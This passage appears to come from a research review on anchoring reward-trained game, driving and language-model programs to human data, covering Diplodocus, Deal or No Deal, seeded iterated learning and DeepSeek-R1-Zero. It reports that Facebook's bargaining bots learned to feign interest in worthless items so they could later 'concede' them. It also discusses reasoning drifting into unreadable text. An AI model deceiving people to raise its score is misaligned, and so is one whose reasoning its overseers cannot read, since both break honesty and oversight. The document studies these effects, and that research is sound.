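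In the earlier worked example, people play move A with probability 0.60 and move B with probability 0.05, and B is slightly better, with a value of 0.55 against 0.50. We again ignore the other moves. At λ = 0.1, the difference in value multiplies B's odds relative to A by exp(0.05/0.1), or about 1.65. This raises the odds from 1/12, or about 0.08, to about 0.14, so B gets 12 per cent of the probability. At λ = 0.01, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148, and B gets 93 per cent. The two moves are equally likely at λ ≈ 0.02, which is the difference in value divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the human probabilities.

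The coefficient λ therefore sets how large a gain is needed to justify departing from human play. In this example, a small gain outweighs a strong human preference at 0.01 but not at 0.1. In an ordinary tree search, the gain needed falls as the search gets longer. Here it stays fixed, except that the search for Diplomacy adds an amount to λ that shrinks towards zero as the calculation runs.

### When search makes a human model more accurate

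In chess and Go, the constant c in the tree search plays a similar role to λ. Jacob and colleagues' tests of human-trained networks with 50 simulations, mentioned earlier, covered several values of c and players of different strengths. The table gives the percentage of human moves matched.

| Players predicted | Network alone | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100–1199 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
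| Chess, rated 1500–1599 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900–1999 | 53.2 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Search improved the predictions for every group when c was large enough, but the threshold differed between groups. For the weakest chess players, search was worse than the network alone at c = 2, while for the 1900-rated players and the Go professionals it was still better at c = 1. Jacob and colleagues suggest that stronger players plan further ahead and are more sensitive to small differences in value. Search also helped more when players had more time to think. For 1900-rated players, the best setting gained about 1 point in three-minute games and about 2 points in games that started with 15 minutes on the clock.

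More simulations should have about the same effect as a smaller c, because the weight of the prior falls roughly as c/√N. By that rule, about 800 simulations at c = 2 would give the prior as little weight as 50 simulations at c = 0.5, a setting that was less accurate than the network alone in all four rows. The experiment didn't include longer searches, so this is only an estimate.

The networks with search were also much stronger. At c = 2, they scored 88 per cent against the same networks without search in both games. At c = 0.5, they scored 94 per cent in chess and 96 per cent in Go, but were worse models of people. Strength and likeness to people rose together only up to a point. KataGo's self-play networks, tested without a human prior, matched only 35 to 43 per cent of the professional moves.

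In Diplomacy, a little anchoring also made the program stronger. Jacob and colleagues had one search program play six copies of the network that imitates people. The program averaged 46.5 per cent without an anchor. With a weak anchor (λ = 0.001), it averaged 52.7 per cent and also predicted human orders better. With a stronger one (λ = 0.1), it predicted them as accurately as the imitation network did but averaged only 21.1 per cent.

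The gain at λ = 0.001 likely comes from applying the formula to every player in the calculation. Without an anchor, the search assumes that the other six players are also looking for an equilibrium, and plans for orders they may never give. Anchoring shifts its planning toward orders that people might plausibly write.

### Diplodocus against human players

Diplodocus, the program in the 2022 paper, combines this search with DORA's training loop. The imitation network stays fixed as the anchor throughout training. Because people differ in how well they play, Diplodocus draws λ for each simulated player from a set of values. A player with a high λ behaves much like the imitation network, and one with a low λ plays almost entirely for its score. The researchers trained two versions: Diplodocus-Low, with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High, with values of 0.01 and 0.1.

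Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001 on every turn after the first, which in the worked example would give almost all the probability to B. It therefore uses the anchor mainly to predict the other players and to learn which positions are good when the others play like people. On the first turn it uses λ = 0.01, so that its openings are more varied and closer to human ones.

During training, Diplodocus-High improved its score while still predicting human orders accurately, whereas DNVI and DORA did far worse on both measures. In the mixed group of programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored an average of 28 and 29 per cent. Bakhtin and colleagues then organized 200 games, each with one program and six humans. The 62 participants knew that every game included a program but not which player it was. One of the programs, BRBot, had trained against copies of the imitation network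 and learned to exploit them.

| Player | Games | Average score | Elo rating | Rank among 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 50 | 27% | 181 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked human | 13 | 25% | 162 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 50 | 26% | 152 | 3 |
| BRBot | 50 | 23% | 119 | 6 |
| DORA | 50 | 13% | −20 | 32 |

The ranking covers players with at least five games. The standard errors of the programs' scores are 3 to 4 points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people or BRBot. Diplodocus's lead over DORA is much larger than the error. DORA, which has the same kind of training loop without an anchor, finished slightly below the average for seven equal players.

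Three expert players also reviewed 28 games each, seven from each program, without knowing which program had played. Each named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed sharply on the details, with one calling Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another calling it "very weak".

One expert criticized DORA for failing to allow for vindictiveness. In one game it kept acting as if a neighbour would not attack, although the neighbour did. A program that has played only against copies of itself has not had to learn how long a person will hold a grudge.

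### Driving with thirty minutes of human data

Driving is a harder test of conventions because unwritten ones matter so much. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated drivers in traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large set of sensor recordings from self-driving cars. In each nine-second scene, the simulated cars start where the real ones did and must reach the real ones' final positions. A car gets +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

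The researchers trained a small imitation network on 10 minutes to 30 hours of human driving in Waymo's cars. They then froze it as the anchor and trained a new network by self-play for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving. They penalized the new network by 0.075 times the KL divergence between it and the anchor in the situations it encountered. The new network started from random weights, so the experiment tests whether an anchor can guide self-play towards human driving, not whether self-play erases human-like driving that a network has already learned.

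This penalty measures the divergence from the human side, whereas Diplodocus measures it from the program's side, so the exp(Q/λ) formula doesn't apply to the driving program.

Cornelisse and colleagues compared their program with SMART, which learns by imitation, and with self-play without an anchor. In the main test, the program drove one car while all the others followed their recorded paths. The results cover 10,000 scenes that were not in the training data.

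| Program | Human driving data | Any collision | At-fault collision | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 17.9% | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

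With 30 minutes of data, the anchor cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and 60 times as much data did not reduce them further. The remaining collisions were also less severe. About 50 of the 213 at-fault collisions without the anchor changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, compared with about one of the 62 with it.

The anchored car left the road more often, however, and the overall failure rate barely changed. It completed 96.8 per cent of scenes without either kind of failure, against 96.7 per cent without the anchor.

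The anchor, the 30-minute imitation network, was also a poor driver, completing only 37 per cent of the scenes by itself. The self-play network learned to drive from its own experience and took mainly its style from the anchor.

### How alien the unanchored drivers were

Cornelisse and colleagues warn that self-play with a simple reward could produce cars that drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. The differences they measured were milder. Drivers without an anchor went too fast, squeezed through narrow gaps and swerved around other cars. At any given moment they were, on average, 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the human driver along the route and 2.4 metres to the side. With the anchor, these errors fell to 5.6 and 1.3 metres.

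Much of this haste comes from the reward. The training discounts later rewards, as is common in reinforcement learning, here by 1 per cent for each tenth of a second. The unanchored cars finished in 3.8 seconds on average and the anchored ones in 6.4, so the +1 for arriving was discounted to about 0.68 for the first group and 0.53 for the second. People in the recordings took up to nine seconds. Speeding was therefore the better strategy under this reward, rather than an arbitrary convention like keeping left. A penalty for speeding might have removed some of the haste without any human data.

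Still, the unanchored program, trained on reward alone, kept moving away from human driving even after it had learned to drive well. Its KL divergence from the anchor rose throughout training, although it reached its destinations about as often as the anchored version.

On a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, unanchored self-play scored 0.680 and anchored self-play scored 0.725. More human data didn't raise the anchored score. SMART, an imitation model trained on 52 days of data, scored 0.755. Imitation produced the most human-like movement, but it also produced more collisions than anchored self-play.

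The recorded cars are a weak substitute for people because they can't react. A car that would have braked in reality drives on into the program's car. On 200 especially busy scenes, the anchored program caused collisions in 2.6 per cent of runs and the unanchored one in 4.9 per cent. SMART, with its 52 days of data, caused them in 2.7 per cent. When the other cars followed simple rules for keeping their distance, and so could react, the rates for self-play were closer, at 2.8 per cent with the anchor and 3.8 per cent without it.

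The "thirty minutes" covers only the driving that the imitation network copied. Self-play took its roads, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, or 125 hours of recordings. With the same 30 minutes of human driving but only 100 scenes, the program caused collisions in 18 per cent of the busy runs. The variety of scenes mattered far more than the amount of human driving.

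### Whether self-play alone is enough

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues claimed in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) that naturalistic driving emerges from self-play without human data. This appears to contradict the result for the unanchored drivers, but their system, GIGAFLOW, used very different rewards. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, GIGAFLOW needed nine individually tuned reward terms and random variation in the simulation. Such variation can include making some cars blind to their surroundings so that the others learn caution.

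Self-play can therefore produce natural-looking driving without copying any driver, if people adjust the reward until the driving looks right. Those adjustments are human input, as the shaped rewards were for OpenAI Five. GIGAFLOW is evidence that human-like driving doesn't require human recordings, but much weaker evidence that it would emerge from a reward for safe arrival alone. Cornelisse and colleagues didn't compare their method with GIGAFLOW, so their results don't show which approach works better among people.

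The two approaches probably suit different kinds of convention. A programmer can write a penalty for speeding or for driving on the wrong side. A rule for who goes first when several cars reach a junction at once is harder to write, whereas an anchor needs only examples. But 30 minutes of data is only 200 scenes, and in many of the dataset's scenes the car hardly interacts with anyone. The anchor may have learned from those scenes how fast people drive and how much space they leave, but much less about how they negotiate a crowded junction.

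## Negotiation bots and language models: human language under a winning objective

An order in Diplomacy helps an ally only if it matches what the ally expects, and a sentence works only if the listener understands it. A program that first learns to talk from people and is then trained to get better results can change what it bargains for and how it uses words. Researchers have measured such changes since 2017, first in small bargaining and translation programs and later in large language models, which learn to continue text from enormous amounts of human writing. Almost all of these programs start from human data, so researchers can test directly whether the later training overwrites what the programs learned from people.

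### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, collected 5,808 typed conversations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person had private point values for the items, totaling 10 for the whole set. After ten turns they could give up without a deal, and both would score zero.

A network trained to imitate these conversations wrote fluently but compromised too readily. The researchers made a copy and had it bargain with the original in 4,086 simulated conversations, rewarding the copy for its final score. They also tried planning ahead, much as AlphaGo did with rollouts. At each turn, the program generated ten possible messages, simulated five endings for each and sent the message with the highest average score.

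Two safeguards kept the copy close to human language. Lewis and colleagues kept the original network fixed, because updating both bargainers had "led to divergence from human language", and they gave the copy one update on the human conversations after every four reinforcement learning updates. The drift from human language without these safeguards is the paper's best-known finding, but they give no figures for it.

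The table shows average scores out of 10, with the opponent's score in brackets.

| Program | Against the imitation network | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 (5.5) | 4.7 (5.8) | 76.5% |
| Imitation, then self-play | 7.1 (4.2) | 4.3 (5.0) | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 (5.1) | 5.2 (5.4) | 72.1% |
| Self-play and planning | 8.3 (4.2) | 4.6 (4.2) | 57.2% |

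Self-play raised the program's score by 1.7 points against the imitation network it had practised on, but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The paper's introduction claims that reinforcement learning beat imitation in negotiations with people, but this is true only for conversations that ended in a deal, where the average rose from 6.2 to 6.4, or for the score relative to the opponent's. The trained programs often repeated the same demand in new words. This worked on the imitation network, but people preferred to walk away with nothing.

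Lewis and colleagues measured human-likeness in two ways. The first was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a network is choosing between when it predicts a person's next word. Perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.86 after self-play, so the network's KL divergence from human language grew by about 0.07 per word. For the second, they ranked 2,083 human messages by how strongly the program favoured them and recorded the position of the message a person had actually sent. The average position was 522 for imitation, 518 after self-play, 844 with planning and 860 with both self-play and planning.

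Planning leaves the network's weights unchanged, but it moved the choice of messages much further from human choices than self-play did. With the safeguards on, the network kept most of what it had learned from people, but the search overrode it, just as search overrode Maia-2's imitation of chess masters. Lewis and colleagues add that some of the divergence may come from a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

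Some changes left the grammar intact but altered how the programs used language. The people in the training conversations were generally honest, but the trained programs sometimes feigned interest in a worthless item so that they could later "concede" it. The program with both self-play and planning also opened messages with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer. In the human conversations those words usually came at the end, so a program planning ahead would predict that an offer following them would succeed.

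The paper, published in June, describes a routine training problem. Training could produce text that people can't follow, which is useless in a program meant to negotiate with them, so the Facebook researchers fixed one partner's weights and mixed in human data. They then tested the bots on people and released the code and the conversations. News stories that summer reported instead that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm because they had invented a secret language.

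### Imitation before self-play, and again during it

*On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) examines how to combine imitation and self-play. Pairs of networks played games in which a speaker describes something and a listener identifies it. For a fixed amount of example data, imitation followed by self-play worked better than the reverse order.

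A small version of the game, with ten things to name and ten words, shows why. When the networks first learned a few words by imitation, self-play filled in sensible words for the rest. When self-play came first, the networks invented a code that worked. Imitation then corrected only the words in the examples, which left one word standing for two things and broke the code.

UniMaia, the chess system that learned from human games after self-play, seems to contradict this. The difference is probably that the rules of chess determine what counts as a threat, so a system learns facts in self-play that also help it predict people. The word for an object is arbitrary, so an invented code doesn't help a system learn English and has to be unlearned.

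Starting with imitation was not enough to protect the language. In a harder game, where the speaker described one of ten photographs in English, one stage of imitation followed by one of self-play did much worse than alternating between them. With alternation, performance in English usually fell after each round of self-play and recovered after the next round of imitation, ending higher overall. Lowe and colleagues treat imitation and self-play as constraints that the final language has to satisfy together.

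Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, measured the loss of English in a translation game. One network translates French into English, and another translates that English into German. The reward depends only on the German, so the English serves only to pass information between the networks. Both networks had first learned from human translations. At the start, their BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, were 15.7 for German and 29.4 for English.

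| Further training | Change in German | Change in English |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for German only | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Same, with the English-writing network frozen | +5.3 | 0 |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | About 0 |

Training on the reward alone cut the English score by a third, while the German improved. The first network repeated words and full stops and invented strings such as "acacgame". Limiting the length of the English still left a loss of 6 points.

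In each generation of seeded iterated learning, a copy of the network, called the teacher, trains briefly for the reward and then produces example translations. The original, called the student, imitates those examples for a limited number of steps and becomes the starting point for the next generation. Because regular patterns are quicker to learn than quirks, limiting the imitation tends to give the student the teacher's progress without its odd usages. Lu and colleagues found that in most generations the student's English was more regular than its teacher's.

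They also compared seeded iterated learning with mixing imitation of the original human data into the reward training. A small weight on imitation gave nearly the same German score but let the English drift. Larger weights stopped the drift, but the largest scored 3.6 points lower on German than seeded iterated learning.

Their most useful experiment on overwriting removed the protection partway through. When they stopped the generations after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with the reward alone, the English score fell sharply while the German kept improving. Tens of thousands of protected steps had not made the network's English stable. This is close to the missing AlphaStar experiment, which would have removed the human anchor.

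*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up from the same group, found that networks trained by seeded iterated learning could write acceptable English while becoming worse at predicting text written by people. Mixing in human data avoided this but sometimes led to a collapse late in training, so the paper combines the two methods to limit both problems.

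### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Developers usually pretrain large language models on human text, then fine-tune them to imitate example answers, then apply reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek skipped the imitation stage for R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company started from a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly Chinese and English, and rewarded it for correct answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and for putting its reasoning between the right markers. R1-Zero had no opponent, so this wasn't self-play, but as in self-play, the reward depended on the outcome and not on resemblance to human reasoning.

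R1-Zero's training took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its reasoning also became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

Guo and colleagues counted ten words associated with self-checking, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on and surged after step 8,000. But at step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum answer length, and answers became much longer, which may explain part of the surge. People also say "wait" when they notice a mistake, so the model was using a human habit more often and not necessarily moving away from human language.

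The language mixing is better evidence of drift because the team tested it separately. They trained a smaller model that had started from human-readable examples. When they rewarded only correct answers, its reasoning mixed languages more and more as training went on. Adding a reward for the share of words in the intended language kept the mixing stable, with little effect on mathematics performance and a slightly lower coding score.

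For the released model, R1, DeepSeek used this language reward and several rounds of imitation.

| Test | R1-Zero | After imitating a few thousand rewritten solutions | After the first reinforcement learning stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
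| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |

The final model was far better at ordinary requests and recovered its AIME score, but it still scored 9 points lower than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and 4 points lower on science.

For these stages, DeepSeek went back to the pretrained model instead of continuing from R1-Zero, and started by training it on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Annotators and another language model had rewritten the solutions in a conversational first person, because R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. R1-Zero's lower scores for following instructions are also weak evidence that reinforcement learning erased anything, because R1-Zero never had the imitation stage that normally teaches this skill, and the comparison doesn't include the pretrained model.

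### A proof that rewards permit drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define language drift as the average KL divergence, KL(human ‖ model), between a distribution of human reasoning and answers and the model's distribution. They prove that imitation training on a fixed dataset keeps drift below a finite limit. They also prove that a reward for correct answers alone allows drift of any size, because two models with the same accuracy earn the same reward even if one reasons in gibberish.

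They also prove a more pessimistic theorem, that loosening any limit a developer sets on drift always raises the maximum possible reward. They conclude that developers can't keep a model's reasoning readable without losing some performance on the hardest tasks.

The conclusion depends heavily on how Sullivan and Koller define drift. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and a model writes its correct solutions exactly as people do but gives a wrong one only once in a million attempts. Its divergence from people is about 2.3. At one wrong answer in a billion it is about 3.6, and it grows without limit as errors disappear, even though every sentence remains readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that kept to human reasoning would have to attach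 correct answers to incorrect arguments, so the meaning of its words would have changed. That reply is good where no human solution exists, but weaker where some people reason correctly, because the model could reason like them more often. They also say that the theorems don't establish how much drift a practical level of performance requires.

Their experiments partly address that. Reinforcement learning caused more drift than imitation training when the task was new to the model, meaning it had to find behaviour it could not already draw out of the pretrained network. Separate runs that started from the same model and used the same data also developed different language quirks, much as AlphaZero's runs settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez.

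### Language models that play games

Some recent projects train language models by self-play. *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites the step from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero as its inspiration. Its models play Adversarial Taboo, in which one player tries to get the other to say a secret word. The models first imitated games played by GPT-4, with a KL penalty for departing from their original behaviour, so the design is closer to AlphaGo Master than to AlphaGo Zero. Self-play then improved their scores on a range of reasoning tests.

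*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on noughts and crosses, a three-card poker game and a simple negotiation. A model with 4 billion parameters raised its average score on eight reasoning tests it had not trained on from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Imitating 25,000 games by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7 per cent.

Liu and colleagues also found that under ordinary reinforcement learning, the models began leaving their reasoning blank after about 200 of the 400 training steps, and their gains on other tests vanished. They prevented this by keeping a separate average score for each seat in each game and rewarding a player only for beating that average, so that the advantage of moving first no longer counted as skill. The starting model and the games were the same in both cases, so whether the models kept writing out their reasoning depended on how training calculated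 rewards.

There is still little evidence comparing language models with human negotiators. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) took 1,000 negotiations from human games, had language models negotiate in the same situations and used another model to label the tactics. All the models were poor at reassurance and sharing personal thoughts. One model, which had learned R1's style by imitating its outputs, negotiated much less like people than the most human-like model did. This gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning, because that model learned by imitation and the models also differed in size and origin.

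A popular method for fine-tuning language models is also called self-play, but in it the model's own answers always lose to answers from a human or expert dataset. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this amounts to imitation, since it pulls the model towards the dataset. Results from such a method are not evidence of what training to win does.

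### The AlphaZero analogy

Silver and Hassabis wrote in 2017 that human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable, and that AI research had long hoped to do without it. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect new agents to gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes their view that what human data can teach in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit". Guo and colleagues argue that copying human reasoning caps a model's performance. As far as ability goes, later results support these views. Sullivan and Koller attribute recent progress, including solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, mainly to reinforcement learning.

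The same analogy can be a warning that if training for reward takes a program beyond human data, it may also remove the human-like motives a language model picks up from human text. The usual reply is that a pretrained model starts with human dispositions, whereas AlphaZero started with random weights.

The answer is right about AlphaZero, but starting from human data didn't protect the Diplomacy program DNVI or the English in the translation game. The difference in starting weights also limits the optimistic use of the analogy. Despite its name, R1-Zero did not start from scratch, so AlphaGo Master is the closer comparison. Guo and colleagues say that pretraining had exposed R1-Zero to a great deal of reasoning, so it could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

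The amount of training supports the reassuring view, though less than it might seem. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, R1-Zero would have generated about 0.2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning, less than 2 per cent of the text it had pretrained on. But this training still changed how R1-Zero wrote, and developers can train for longer.

The breadth of the reward matters more. In Go, every move can affect the result, so training for wins puts pressure on all of a program's play. A reward for correct mathematics puts no direct pressure on how a model treats an upset user. That behavior could survive because nothing opposes it, or fade because training never exercises it, as the NetHack program's deeper skills did. A broader reward would exercise more of a model's dispositions but would also penalize any that lowered its score. The closest example in these studies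 is the bargaining programs' feigned interest, since the human data were mostly honest and pretending raised the programs' scores. Lewis and colleagues describe it as a tactic but don't count how often it occurred, and none of the studies measured anything that could be called a motive.

The last difference is whether anything holds the model near its human starting point. R1-Zero had a weak KL penalty, but DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed change without limiting how far it could go. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) describes a model that sets and solves its own problems, with a KL term that compares it with the model it started from. That fixed reference anchors the model, though to a pretrained model and not directly to people. R1's language reward is narrower than either penalty because it checks only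 which language the words belong to, so a model could earn it in full with English words in an order that no English speaker would understand.
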